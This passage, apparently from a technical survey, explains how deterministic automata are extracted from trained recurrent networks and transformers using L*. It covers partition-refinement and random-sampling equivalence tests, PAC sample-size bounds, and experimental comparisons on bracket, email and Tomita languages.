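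An experimenter can also avoid the threshold by extracting an automaton that keeps probabilities. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) extends the Myhill–Nerode idea from accepted strings to next-token distributions, so that two prefixes are equivalent if the model's predictions agree after every continuation. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (Mayr and Yovine, 2024) adapts this to models whose output is restricted to, for instance, the $k$ likeliest tokens, which gives all other tokens a probability of zero. If only the probabilities of whole strings are available, the algorithm in *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (2024) can infer the next-token probabilities from them.

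### More than two outputs

Some networks sort strings into several classes. The corresponding automaton is a Moore machine, which has an output label at each state where a DFA has only accept or reject. L\* needs little change. Each cell of the table holds a label, and two rows differ if their labels differ in any column.

Adriaensen and Maene use this for networks trained to predict which symbols may come next. Each label records whether each of the $|\Sigma|$ symbols and the end marker is valid, so there are $2^{|\Sigma|+1}$ possible labels. In the language $(01)^*$, for example, 0 and the end marker are valid at the start, only 1 is valid after a 0, and nothing is valid after a dead prefix. These three states have different labels, so column ε separates them all. With accept-or-reject answers, L\* would need the suffix 1 to distinguish the prefix 0 from a dead one.

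If the output is a real number, the experimenter first has to divide its range into intervals. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, did this in a competition on extracting simple models from networks. They sorted the network's outputs on a set of validation strings, cut the list into groups of equal size, and took the mean of each group. A new output gets the label of the nearest mean. Their example has nine values and three groups:

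| Label | Values | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| $b_1$ | 0.01, 0.015, 0.02 | 0.015 |
| $b_2$ | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.45 |
| $b_3$ | 0.7, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.83 |

(The competition report gives the first mean as 0.105, apparently a misprint.) The outputs 0.01, 0.3, 0.5, 0.99 and 0.2 then become $b_1, b_2, b_2, b_3, b_1$. This amounts to using two thresholds, at about 0.23 and 0.64, and scores close to either raise the same difficulty as before.

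More intervals allow a more precise model but require more computation to learn it. Muškardin and colleagues used between 10 and 20 intervals for nine of the ten networks and 200 for the other. The resulting Moore machines had between 55 and 1,412 states. To predict a number, they looked up the mean for the state that a string reaches, and the mean squared error was below one millionth for every network. How good this is depends on how widely the outputs vary, since a tiny error is easy to achieve when all the outputs are tiny.

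### Transformers and other architectures as teachers

Any network that returns a decision for every string can answer membership queries. Newer recurrent designs, such as the state-space model Mamba, also carry a fixed-size state from one symbol to the next, so the experimenter can save that state and resume from it, as with an LSTM.

Transformers can be queried in the same way, but they partly lose this shortcut. If each position can draw only on earlier ones, the software can store what it computed for a prefix, but it must keep vectors for every position and compare each new symbol with all the earlier ones. In a bidirectional transformer, a new symbol can change the vectors at every position, so each string needs a fresh run. da Silva and Yovine used a bidirectional transformer for their bracket experiment. Because each query took a lot of computation, they raised both the error rate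 and the failure probability allowed by their random equivalence test from 0.005 to 0.05. They also tried a left-to-right version, but it rejected every non-empty string they sampled, and the extracted automaton had a single state.

A transformer has no recurrent state, so equivalence tests that divide up the hidden states need a substitute. Adriaensen and Maene use the vector just before the transformer's output layer. They recovered the intended automaton in all three runs for five of seven languages. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, use the final vector of a special token that summarises the string. They point out that a transformer has no real transition from one such vector to the next, so they build a recurrent-style machine that imitates the transformer and run L\* on that. Adriaensen and Maene consider this extra step redundant. The membership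 answers also come from the imitation, so wherever it differs from the transformer, L\* learns the imitation's language instead of the transformer's.

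## Testing equivalence by refining a partition of hidden states

Answering a membership query takes only the network's yes or no output. For equivalence queries, Weiss and colleagues also use the hidden vectors. If two strings produce nearly the same hidden vector, the network will probably treat their continuations alike, so a test that follows one string can skip the other. It is hard to know how close the vectors must be for this to hold. Their program starts by treating all vectors as interchangeable and refines that assumption a little each time it finds two strings that contradict it.

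### From a partition to an automaton

A partition divides the space of hidden vectors into finitely many regions, and $p(h)$ denotes the region that contains the vector $h$. Any partition defines a DFA in the same way as Omlin and Giles's boxes do. Each region is represented by the first vector to reach it, and the region of $h_0$ is the initial state. Applying $f$ to a region's representative determines whether the state accepts. For each symbol, applying $g$ to the representative gives the next vector, whose region is the target of the transition on that symbol. If a vector lands in a region that already has a representative, the program does not follow it further.

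We call the result the partition automaton. Building it takes little computation because the program expands only one vector per region, computing at most $1 + r|\Sigma|$ vectors for $r$ regions and $|\Sigma|$ symbols. However, other vectors in the same region might have led to a different region on the same symbol.

An equivalence query now involves two guesses about the network's language, the hypothesis from L\* and the partition automaton. If they differ on some string, one of them misclassifies it, and running the network on that string shows which. If the hypothesis is wrong, the teacher returns the string to L\* as a counterexample. If the partition automaton is wrong, the teacher refines the partition and compares again. If the two automata are equivalent, the teacher accepts the hypothesis.

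### Exploring both automata in parallel

The program does not have to finish the partition automaton before comparing it with the hypothesis. It builds the one while walking through the other, and stops at the first disagreement. This works because every hypothesis from L\* is minimal. A DFA whose states are all reachable is equivalent to a minimal DFA exactly if each of its states $q$ can be paired with a single state $m(q)$ of the minimal one, such that

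- the initial states form a pair,
- $q$ and $m(q)$ both accept or both reject, and
- $m(\delta(q, a)) = \delta'(m(q), a)$ for every symbol $a$, where $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are the two transition functions.

The program tries to construct this pairing. Whenever it feeds a symbol to the network, it feeds the same symbol to the hypothesis, and it records the hypothesis's current state for each region the network enters. Several regions may have the same hypothesis state, since the partition automaton need not be minimal. But two kinds of conflict show that no pairing exists.

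A classification conflict occurs when the network and the hypothesis disagree on whether to accept the string that the program has just read. The program then returns that string as a counterexample. The first hypothesis for balanced brackets leads to such a conflict. L\* creates a rejecting state for "(" and, with no evidence yet that ")" needs a different one, uses the same state for both. In the resulting two-state automaton, a closing bracket leads from the rejecting state back to the accepting one, so the automaton accepts "))". This string was the first counterexample for both of the bracket networks that Weiss and colleagues trained, a GRU and an LSTM.

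A partitioning conflict occurs when two strings $w_1$ and $w_2$ reach the same region but different hypothesis states. The network and the hypothesis may agree about both strings, so it is not obvious whether the hypothesis or the partition is wrong. The program uses a breadth-first search through pairs of hypothesis states to find a shortest suffix $s$ that separates the two states. Such a suffix must exist because the hypothesis is minimal. The hypothesis accepts one of $w_1s$ and $w_2s$ and rejects the other, but the partition automaton gives both the same answer because it is in the same state after $w_1$ and $w_2$. The program then runs the network on $w_1s$ and $w_2s$.

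If the network contradicts the hypothesis on either string, that string is a counterexample. If the network agrees with the hypothesis on both, it accepts one and rejects the other, so the vectors for $w_1$ and $w_2$ do not belong in the same region, and the program splits that region. Weiss and colleagues point out that each refinement and each state of the extracted automaton therefore has a concrete input that justifies it. A method that fixes its partition in advance can produce extra states because a boundary is in the wrong place.

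Several earlier strings may have led to the same region. The program appends $s$ to each of them and returns a counterexample if any of them yields one, refining the partition only if none does. It gives counterexamples priority because it will return the hypothesis, not the partition automaton, if time runs out. When it finds several, it returns the shortest, since long counterexamples often made the hypothesis much larger without making it generalize well.

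Exploration restarts after a refinement, although in practice the program can often relabel the latest vector and continue. It keeps the refined partition for all later equivalence queries.

(An implementer should check for conflicts in regions that are still waiting for expansion as well as in those already expanded. The published pseudocode checks only the expanded ones and overwrites the hypothesis state noted for the others, so a literal implementation could return a string on which the hypothesis and the network agree. Running both on each string before returning it prevents this.)

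### A conflict between "(" and "(("

The second hypothesis for balanced brackets gives rise to both outcomes. We leave out the letters that the trained networks also had in their alphabet. After the counterexample "))", L\* proposes a three-state automaton that accepts balanced strings without nesting:

| State | Meaning | Accepting? | After "(" | After ")" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (initial) | every bracket is closed | yes | B | D |
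| B | one bracket is open | no | D | A |
| D | no continuation helps | no | D | D |

The automaton sends "((" to the dead state D because L\* has not yet seen any continuation of "((" that the network accepts.

Suppose the network handles shallow nesting correctly and the partition currently has three regions. Region 1 holds the vectors for balanced strings, region 2 those for strings with brackets still open, and region 3 those for strings with an extra closing bracket. The exploration first reads the empty string (region 1, state A), "(" (region 2, state B) and ")" (region 3, state D) without any conflict. It then reads "((", which lands in region 2 while the hypothesis is in state D, and this conflicts with the label B that region 2 already has.

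The suffix ")" separates B from D, since it leads from B to the accepting state A and from D back to D. The program appends it to "(" and "((" and runs the network on the resulting strings, "()" and "(()". The network accepts the first and rejects the second, as the hypothesis does. The partition automaton gives both the same classification, because "(" and "((" lead to the same region. The error is therefore in the partition, and the program splits the region into 2a, which contains the vector for "(", and 2b, which contains the vector for "((".

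If the network had instead accepted "(()" by mistake, the hypothesis would have been wrong and "(()" would have been a counterexample. In this run, neither string could be a counterexample, because L\* had already queried both when it filled its table, and a hypothesis always agrees with the table. A counterexample must be a string outside the table, and the next conflict leads to one.

| String | Region | Hypothesis state | Conflict? |
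|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | A | no |
| ( | 2a | B | no |
| ) | 3 | D | no |
| (( | 2b | D | no |
| | 1 | A | no |
| )( and )) | 3 | D | no |
| ((( | 2b | D | no |
| (() | 2a | D | yes, 2a carries B |

The string "(()" has one bracket open, just like "(", so the network naturally returns to a vector in region 2a. The hypothesis is still in D. The separating suffix is again ")", so the program runs the network on "()" and "(())". The network accepts both, but the hypothesis rejects "(())", so the program returns it as a counterexample. L\* then builds an automaton that is correct to a nesting depth of two.

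"(())" was also the second counterexample for both trained networks, and the program found it in 1.2 seconds for the GRU and 1.6 seconds for the LSTM. Each later counterexample extended the hypothesis by one nesting level, for as long as the network behaved like a bracket checker. These counterexamples reached much greater depths than random sampling did in the same time.

### Splitting a region

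Let $h$ be the vector that caused the conflict and $H$ the set of vectors that had reached the region before it. A refinement should separate $h$ from everything in $H$ without undoing any earlier split. Many refinements do this, and a good one places the boundary so that it also separates future vectors correctly.

Weiss and colleagues fit a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places the boundary between two groups of points so as to leave the widest possible margin on either side. The points enter the calculation only through a measure of similarity between pairs, here

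$$K(x, y) = \exp(-\gamma \lVert x - y \rVert^2),$$

where $\gamma$ is one divided by the number of dimensions. With this choice the boundary can curve, so the new region may be a pocket around $h$. They also set a high penalty for points on the wrong side ($C = 10^4$) to encourage clean splits. Sometimes the SVM still fails to separate $h$ from all of $H$. The program accepts such a split as long as it separates $h$ from at least one earlier vector, because any pair that stays together by mistake can cause another conflict later.

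A decision tree stores the partition. Each internal node holds one SVM, and each leaf is a region. To find the region of a vector, the program starts at the root and evaluates one SVM after another until it reaches a leaf. A refinement replaces one leaf with a node and two new leaves, so it adds exactly one region, whatever the dimension of the vectors. If the tree becomes unbalanced, finding a region can take as many SVM evaluations as there have been splits, but there were few splits in these experiments.

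### How both automata can be wrong

If the partition starts as a single region, the equivalence test can accept a wrong hypothesis. For example, suppose the network accepts exactly the strings without 000, and L\*'s first hypothesis is the one-state automaton that accepts everything. The exploration begins at $h_0$, which the network accepts, and then computes the vectors reached after reading 0 and 1. The network accepts both strings, both vectors lie in the only region, and the hypothesis stays in its only state. There is no conflict, and the region already has a representative, so the exploration ends after three vectors. The partition automaton and the hypothesis agree, but both accept 000, which the network rejects.

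Weiss and colleagues therefore added two safeguards. One was to test extra strings. For the bracket and email networks, they supplied one accepted and one rejected string, which the program tried at every equivalence query. For the smaller regular languages, the program tried 100 random strings of up to ten symbols before it accepted any hypothesis. The first counterexample came from these random strings on three of the seven Tomita grammars, small binary languages from 1982 that are the standard benchmark for extraction.

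The other safeguard is an aggressive first split, which replaces the SVM at the first partitioning conflict. The program computes the mean of the vectors in $H$, finds the $d$ dimensions in which $h$ is furthest from this mean, and cuts the whole space halfway across each of these gaps. Suppose that $h = (0.9, -0.2, 0.4)$, the mean is $(-0.7, -0.1, 0.8)$ and $d = 2$. The gaps are 1.6, 0.1 and 0.4, so the program cuts the first dimension at 0.1 and the third at 0.6, which makes four regions. Weiss and colleagues used $d = 10$, which makes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ regions. They suggest a larger $d$ if an extraction seems to have ended too soon.

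This first split created most of the regions, at least in their experiment with longer time limits, where the final partitions had between 1,029 and 1,035 regions on average. If the first split accounts for 1,024 of these, the SVMs added only about five to eleven.

Both safeguards can fail. Suppose a network over the one-letter alphabet {a} has a single hidden number that counts the letters, with $h_0 = 0$ and $g(h, a) = h + 1$, and accepts a string if $h < 20$. L\* queries ε and a, both of which the network accepts, and proposes the one-state automaton that accepts everything. The exploration visits the vectors 0 and 1, which are in the same region and correspond to the same hypothesis state, and the network accepts both. There is no conflict, so the aggressive split never happens. The random strings contain at most ten a's, and the network accepts those too. The teacher therefore accepts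 the automaton, although the network rejects every string of 20 or more a's and the minimal DFA for its language has 21 states. Supplying a single rejected string in advance would have exposed the error.

If, for every region, $f$ gave all the reachable vectors the same answer and $g$ sent them all into the same region on each symbol, the partition automaton would accept exactly the network's language, and so would any hypothesis equivalent to it. But the exploration tests $f$ only on the vectors it visits and $g$ only on one vector per region. In the counting example, the vector 19 lies in the same region as 0, and the next a takes it to a vector that the network rejects. Weiss and colleagues say that agreement between the two automata does not guarantee agreement with the network, and they leave such a guarantee to future work.

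### Experiments on random automata, 2018–2022

The published measurements come from small LSTM and GRU networks and are now mainly of historical interest as the baseline for later methods. In their 2018 conference paper, Weiss and colleagues reported on 54 networks they had trained on random regular languages. For 36 of these networks, the final extracted automaton accepted exactly the intended language.

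Weiss and colleagues published a larger experiment online in 2022. They generated 30 random minimal DFAs, ten each with five states and three letters, five states and five letters, and ten states and three letters. On each DFA they trained three two-layer LSTMs and three two-layer GRUs, with hidden sizes of 50, 100 and 500, for a total of 180 networks. Each extraction had a 30-second limit, after which the program returned L\*'s latest hypothesis. They compared each automaton with its network on the training strings and on 1,000 random strings at each of the lengths 10, 50, 100 and 1,000.

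Most runs ended before the limit. For every group of ten networks whose average test accuracy rounded to 100%, the automata's agreement with the networks also rounded to 100% at every string length. The average time per group ranged from 3 to 31 seconds. The hardest groups were the networks of size 50 trained on ten-state languages. Their average test accuracies were only 91% for the LSTMs and 94% for the GRUs, and the automata extracted from them averaged about 70 states.

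An extracted automaton can be too small even when agreement rounds to 100%. In one group of GRUs, the extracted automata averaged 4.9 states although every intended DFA had five, so at least one extracted automaton had too few states to accept the intended language. Either the network it came from had learned a simpler language or the teacher had accepted L*'s hypothesis too soon.

On the same 180 networks, Weiss and colleagues ran two older methods that fix the partition before extraction. The first was Omlin and Giles's grid with two intervals per dimension, the coarsest possible, and a limit of 500 seconds. The second was k-means clustering of the vectors for 5,000 prefixes of training strings. They grouped the vectors into 1, 6, 11 and so on up to 31 clusters, built an automaton from each grouping, and kept the one that agreed best with the network on its test set. They also ran their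 own method again without its safeguards. The table shows average agreement with the network on strings of 1,000 symbols, and the average number of states, for six of the eighteen groups, all with three-letter alphabets.

| Network, hidden size, states of intended DFA | Refinement | Grid | k-means | Refinement without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50, 5 | 100%; 10.8 states | 100%; 16,868 states | 85%; 4.5 states | 63%; 2.2 states |
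| LSTM, 50, 10 | 88%; 67.8 | 94% of the 31% covered; 77,538 | 67%; 6.4 | 65%; 15.8 |
| LSTM, 500, 10 | 100%; 10.0 | no strings covered; 64,720 | 89%; 11.6 | 55%; 1.7 |
| GRU, 50, 5 | 100%; 5.0 | 100%; 21,359 | 100%; 5.0 | 64%; 2.1 |
| GRU, 50, 10 | 92%; 76.2 | 98% of the 14% covered; 100,417 | 83%; 12.4 | 55%; 1.7 |
| GRU, 500, 10 | 100%; 10.0 | no strings covered; 82,378 | 98%; 10.0 | 59%; 2.5 |

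Extraction with the grid often ran out of time with transitions still missing, and an incomplete automaton can classify only the strings it covers. In six of the eighteen groups, the grid's automaton covered essentially all the strings and was as accurate as the one from refinement, but had thousands of times as many states. Its high accuracy in the other groups may mean little, because with at least $2^{50}$ boxes, nearly every vector could have had its own box, and the automaton would then have merely recorded what the program had already explored.

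Clustering did much better than the grid. For GRUs trained on five-state languages, it matched refinement almost exactly but was slower. It did clearly worse on the LSTMs, and Weiss and colleagues could not explain why. They allowed at most 31 clusters, and the best results for some groups used an average of 31 or nearly 31, so a higher limit might have helped those groups.

The last column gives the results without the two safeguards. Weiss and colleagues reduced the first split to a single dimension and removed the random strings. In eleven of the eighteen groups, none of the ten runs produced a counterexample, so the teacher accepted the first hypothesis every time. The automata averaged around two states, and all but one of the groups averaged less than 0.7 seconds per run. This is the failure from the 000 example, in which the two automata agree because both reflect only the shortest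 strings. Since the experiment removed both safeguards together, it does not show how much each contributes.

### Splitting with a hyperplane

Fitting an SVM takes time, and it may be more than the job needs. Wickramasinghe and colleagues presented a simpler split at the International Conference on Explainable AI for Neural and Symbolic Methods, in Marbella in October 2025, and the proceedings followed in 2026. Given two vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$ that should not share a region, they compute

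$$z = h_2 - h_1, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2), \qquad b = -z \cdot m,$$

and sort every vector $h$ in the region by the sign of $d(h) = z \cdot h + b$. The boundary $d(h) = 0$ is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a straight line in many dimensions. It passes through the midpoint between $h_1$ and $h_2$ at right angles to the line that joins them.

Take $h_1 = (0.2, 0.8)$ and $h_2 = (0.6, 0)$. Then $z = (0.4, -0.8)$, $m = (0.4, 0.4)$ and $b = 0.16$, so $d(h_1) = -0.4$ and $d(h_2) = 0.4$. A new vector $(0.5, 0.3)$ has $d = 0.12$, so it is grouped with $h_2$. In general, the rule assigns each vector to whichever of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is nearer. It requires no fitting, and it always separates two distinct vectors, because $d(h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2$ and $d(h_1)$ is the negative of this. But it ignores the other vectors in the region, which an SVM would take into account.

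Wickramasinghe and colleagues also changed the search. Their program goes through strings in lexicographic order, up to the longest length in the training data, and compares the hypothesis, the partition and the network on each. If the hypothesis and the partition disagree, the program checks which one matches the network, as before. It also splits any region that contains both accepted and rejected vectors, taking $h_1$ as the vector that doesn't fit and $h_2$ as the mean of the others. The search stops when the strings are more than five symbols longer than the last counterexample, when the program has made more than ten refinements without finding a counterexample, or after ten seconds.

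They tested this on 27 regular languages, the seven Tomita grammars and twenty more, training one LSTM and one GRU for each. Each network had one layer of 16 units. The automaton agreed completely with the network, to two decimal places, for 25 of the LSTMs and 23 of the GRUs. These included networks that had learned the wrong language, such as the two trained on strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which were 83% accurate. The figures cover all strings of up to 15 symbols for binary alphabets (about 65,500 strings) and up to 10 symbols for three-letter alphabets (about 88,600). The equivalence test searched strings from the same range, so the figures don't measure agreement on longer strings.

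To compare speeds, they replaced the hyperplanes with SVMs in their own program and changed nothing else. Total running times are not very informative, because 18 of the 27 LSTM extractions with hyperplanes, and 22 with SVMs, used the full ten seconds. The time until the last refinement or counterexample is a better measure. It was shorter with hyperplanes for 23 of the LSTMs and 20 of the GRUs, and both differences were statistically significant ($p = 0.004$ and $p = 0.042$). For the language of strings that contain 101, for example, the LSTM extraction made its last change after 1.74 seconds with hyperplanes and 6.67 with SVMs. SVMs were faster for a few languages. For strings whose third symbol is 0, the time was 5.85 seconds with hyperplanes and 0.44 with SVMs.

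Starting with more than one region did not save time. Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran k-means on the LSTMs' hidden vectors to get two to five initial regions. The program then needed fewer refinements, but the clustering took about as much time as this saved ($p = 0.97$ for a difference in total time).

In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud (2025) also partition the hidden states, but to test approximate equivalence with weighted automata, which assign each string a number rather than a yes-or-no answer.

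The worst result among the 27 languages was for RL13, the language of strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. The LSTM had learned it with 99% accuracy, but the extracted automaton agreed with the LSTM on only 68% of strings. A DFA for RL13 has to track the last five symbols, so it needs $2^5 = 32$ states, far more than most of the other languages need. The program had reached 28 states when the ten seconds ran out, and its last change came only 0.02 seconds earlier, so more time might well have helped. The GRU for the same language was only 88% accurate, and its automaton had already grown to 45 states, with 90% agreement.

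The other poor LSTM result is for RL19, the language of strings made up of at least three 0s followed by an even number of 1s. The automaton agreed with the network on 94% of strings, but this figure is misleadingly high because the network rejects most strings, so an automaton can score well by rejecting nearly everything. The precision and F1 score that Wickramasinghe and colleagues report imply that the automaton accepted only about a tenth of the strings that the network accepts.

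## Testing equivalence by random sampling

In 1987, Angluin suggested replacing the equivalence query with random sampling. The teacher draws random strings, runs the network and the hypothesis on each, and returns a string on which they differ as a counterexample. If they agree on the whole sample, it accepts the hypothesis. Partition refinement requires access to the hidden vectors, but sampling needs only yes-or-no answers, so it works for any acceptor. Sampling also makes it possible to quantify how wrong an accepted hypothesis might still be, which partition refinement does not, and a short calculation gives the number of strings to draw.

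### How many strings are enough

Fix a probability distribution $D$ over strings, and let the error of a hypothesis be the probability that it disagrees with the network on a string drawn from $D$. The experimenter chooses two small numbers. The first, $\varepsilon$, is the largest error to tolerate. The second, $\delta$, is the largest acceptable probability of ending up with a worse hypothesis than that. (In this section $\delta$ is a probability, not a transition function.)

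Chen, Lii and colleagues (2015), in *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis*, compare the test to checking a large shipment for defects by inspecting randomly chosen items. Suppose the hypothesis has an error greater than $\varepsilon$. A single random string fails to expose it with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$, so $n$ independent strings all fail with probability less than

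$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}.$$

For a single test, it would be enough to make this at most $\delta$. But L\* usually makes several equivalence queries, and each bad hypothesis gets its own chance to slip through. Angluin therefore divides $\delta$ among the queries, with $\delta/2$ for the first, $\delta/4$ for the second and $\delta/2^i$ for the $i$-th. These shares never add up to more than $\delta$, however long the run. Solving $e^{-\varepsilon n} \le \delta/2^i$ for $n$ gives the sample size for the $i$-th query:

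$$n(i) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right), \text{ rounded up.}$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the first query takes $100 \times (4.605 + 0.693)$, or 530 strings, and the tenth takes $100 \times (4.605 + 6.931)$, or 1,154. Ten queries together take at most 8,423 strings.

| $\varepsilon$ | $\delta$ | Strings at query 1 | Strings at query 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
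| 0.05 | 0.05 | 74 | 199 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 530 | 1,154 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 761 | 1,384 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 5,299 | 11,537 |

Making $\delta$ ten times smaller, for more certainty, adds only about 230 strings at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, while making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller makes the sample ten times larger. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network, the alphabet or the number of states.

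Each equivalence query needs newly sampled strings, because L\* built the new hypothesis partly from the counterexample in the last sample, so the hypothesis isn't independent of that sample. Retesting the old strings does no harm, but they don't count towards $n(i)$.

### What "probably approximately correct" means

Leslie Valiant introduced this kind of guarantee, known as "probably approximately correct" (PAC), in 1984. For L\*, it means that with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the teacher's random draws, the run does not accept a hypothesis whose error under $D$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. The guarantee does not ensure that the run will end.

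The guarantee also depends on $D$. For example, the one-letter network from the previous section accepts only strings of fewer than 20 a's, while the one-state hypothesis accepts every string. If the teacher draws lengths uniformly from 0 to 10, the hypothesis has zero error, so it satisfies the guarantee for every $\varepsilon$ even though it is wrong about infinitely many strings. If the teacher instead stops with probability 1/10 before each letter, the average length is only 9, but 12% of the strings have 20 or more letters, and a sample of 530 is practically certain to include one.

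Rare strings cause the same difficulty within a single distribution. If the network accepts only one string, a password of 20 binary symbols, and the hypothesis rejects everything, the test will almost certainly miss the difference. The guarantee weights each error by its probability under $D$, regardless of the harm it might do.

For many small languages, wrong hypotheses misclassify enough strings for random sampling to catch them. If lengths are uniform from 0 to 10, about 24% of random binary strings contain 000, so 100 samples will almost certainly include a counterexample to the one-state hypothesis that accepts every string when the target language excludes 000. Weiss and colleagues found that random sampling alone, with up to 1,000 strings per query, was enough to extract all seven Tomita grammars from their networks. Each extraction took about ten seconds, compared with less than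 one second for refinement, because the sampler must test many strings before accepting a hypothesis.

### Limits on states and query length

A network's language may not be regular, and then L\* may never produce a hypothesis that passes the test. *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) applies the sampling version of L\* to networks and limits both the number of states in a hypothesis and the length of membership queries. *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, 2019), a master's thesis that extends this work, gives the full procedure. If L\* needs a membership query longer than the limit, the run stops and returns the last hypothesis. The procedure checks the number of states only after it has built and tested a hypothesis, so the result can slightly exceed the state limit.

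The PAC guarantee holds only if the run ends because a hypothesis passed its test. If the run hits a limit instead, the last hypothesis has failed its test. If the teacher finished the sample and counted the disagreements, that count can still be used to estimate how often the hypothesis disagrees with the network.

Suppose there were $k$ disagreements among $n$ strings. The other $n-k$ strings all agreed, and there are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose which strings these were. If the true error were greater than some $\varepsilon'$, the probability of so few disagreements would therefore be less than $\binom{n}{k}e^{-\varepsilon'(n-k)}$. Mayr sets this equal to $\delta$ and solves for the error that one can still rule out:

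$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{1}{n-k}\left(\ln\binom{n}{k} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

If $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$ and a run hits a limit after its tenth equivalence query, with 3 disagreements among 199 strings, then $\varepsilon^* = (14.07 + 3.00)/196 = 0.087$, so this test supports an error of at most 8.7% with 95% confidence. Keeping $\varepsilon$ at 0.05 and solving for the confidence instead gives a bound of 72 on the failure probability, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The formula is loose, and an exact binomial calculation for the same test bounds the error at just under 4% with 95% confidence. This suggests that the hypothesis meets the original 5% target, even though it failed the test, which allows no disagreements.

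Mayr's experiments, all with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, include cases that met that target and others that missed it. One LSTM misclassified 43% of its test strings. All 20 extraction runs on it hit a limit of ten states and returned automata with 11 to 13 states, but these automata disagreed with the network on less than 5% of strings. For a second LSTM trained on the same language, all 20 runs hit a query-length limit of 12. The resulting automata had 4 to 27 states and all disagreed with the network on more than 5% of strings, though the disagreement never exceeded $\varepsilon^*$.

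The result can also change from one run to the next. The 20 runs on the first LSTM produced six different automata, and the runs on the second produced eleven. Another LSTM, trained on the permitted sequences of actions in an online shop, got only one of 16,000 test strings wrong, but extraction still produced six different automata, with 3 to 13 states. The results vary because different samples contain different counterexamples and many automata can fall within a tolerance of 5%. Repeating an extraction a few times is a simple way to find out how much of the result is due to chance.

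### A race on balanced brackets

Weiss and colleagues compared sampling with refinement on the language of balanced brackets with the letters a–z allowed anywhere, an alphabet of 28 symbols. They trained one GRU and one LSTM to 100% accuracy on about 44,600 strings and gave each method 400 seconds per network. Their sampler drew up to 1,000 uniformly random strings of length 1, then up to 1,000 of length 2, and so on until it found a counterexample. Because it never accepted a hypothesis, it could do worse than refinement only by finding counterexamples more slowly.

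For each of the first eight equivalence queries, the table shows the time taken and the counterexample, or the counterexample's nesting depth if it consisted only of nested brackets. Refinement then found two more counterexamples for the GRU and one more for the LSTM, taking between 8 and 14 seconds for each.

| Query | GRU, refinement | GRU, sampling | LSTM, refinement | LSTM, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
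| 1 | `))`, 1.1 s | `))`, 0.4 s | `))`, 1.4 s | `))`, 1.5 s |
| 2 | depth 2, 1.2 s | `(()i)ma`, 32.6 s | depth 2, 1.6 s | `tg(gu()uh)`, 57.5 s |
| 3 | depth 3, 2.1 s | none | depth 3, 3.1 s | `((wviw(iac)r)mrsnqqb)iew`, 231.5 s |
| 4 | depth 4, 3.1 s | | depth 4, 3.1 s | none |
| 5 | depth 5, 3.8 s | | depth 5, 3.4 s | |
| 6 | depth 6, 4.4 s | | depth 6, 4.7 s | |
| 7 | depth 7, 6.6 s | | depth 7, 6.3 s | |
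| 8 | depth 8, 9.2 s | | depth 8, 9.2 s | |

Hypotheses from refinement were correct up to depth 8 for both networks, while those from sampling were correct up to depth 2 for the GRU and depth 3 for the LSTM. The final automata from refinement agreed with their networks on 99.98% of the training strings, compared with 87.12% for the GRU and 94.19% for the LSTM with sampling.

Random sampling can miss counterexamples because so few strings qualify. L\*'s second hypothesis accepts only balanced strings without nesting, so if the network handles brackets correctly, only a balanced string with nesting can refute it. At length 4 the only such string is "(())", which a uniform draw produces with probability 1 in $28^4 = 614{,}656$. At length 7 there are 615,888 such strings among 13.5 billion, or about one in 21,900. The sampler has only about a 41% chance of finding one by length 10. The next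 hypothesis is harder to refute because the counterexample must have depth 3. At length 24, where the LSTM's sampler found one, about one draw in 13,000 is suitable.

Starting with the shortest strings made the sampler less likely to find a counterexample. At length 50, a uniform string contains exactly four brackets about 20% of the time, and one in sixteen of these has them in the order "(())". Counting strings with more brackets, about one draw in 54 refutes the hypothesis without nesting. But deeper nesting is still too rare to find by sampling at this length, since a string of depth 8 turns up about once in 330 billion draws. The counterexamples would also consist mostly of irrelevant letters, which make L\*'s table much larger.

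The PAC test would have stopped even earlier. If lengths are uniform from 1 to 10, the automaton without nesting has an error of about 0.005%. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, a sample of around 600 strings would contain a counterexample only about 3% of the time, so the teacher would almost always accept. This would be justified because the error under that distribution is far below 1%, but an experimenter interested in nesting would learn nothing about it.

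Sampling did even worse on the LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained on email addresses. In 400 seconds, it found no counterexample apart from the valid address they had supplied, while refinement found seven, each in about eight seconds or less. The shortest valid addresses have seven symbols, and fewer than one in 40 million uniformly random strings of that length is valid.

### Choosing a better distribution

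The easiest improvement is to change the distribution of string lengths. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) generate each string by stopping with a fixed probability $p$ before each symbol, which gives an average length of $1/p - 1$ and every string some chance of being sampled. One can also copy the lengths of the validation strings if the network will process similar strings in use.

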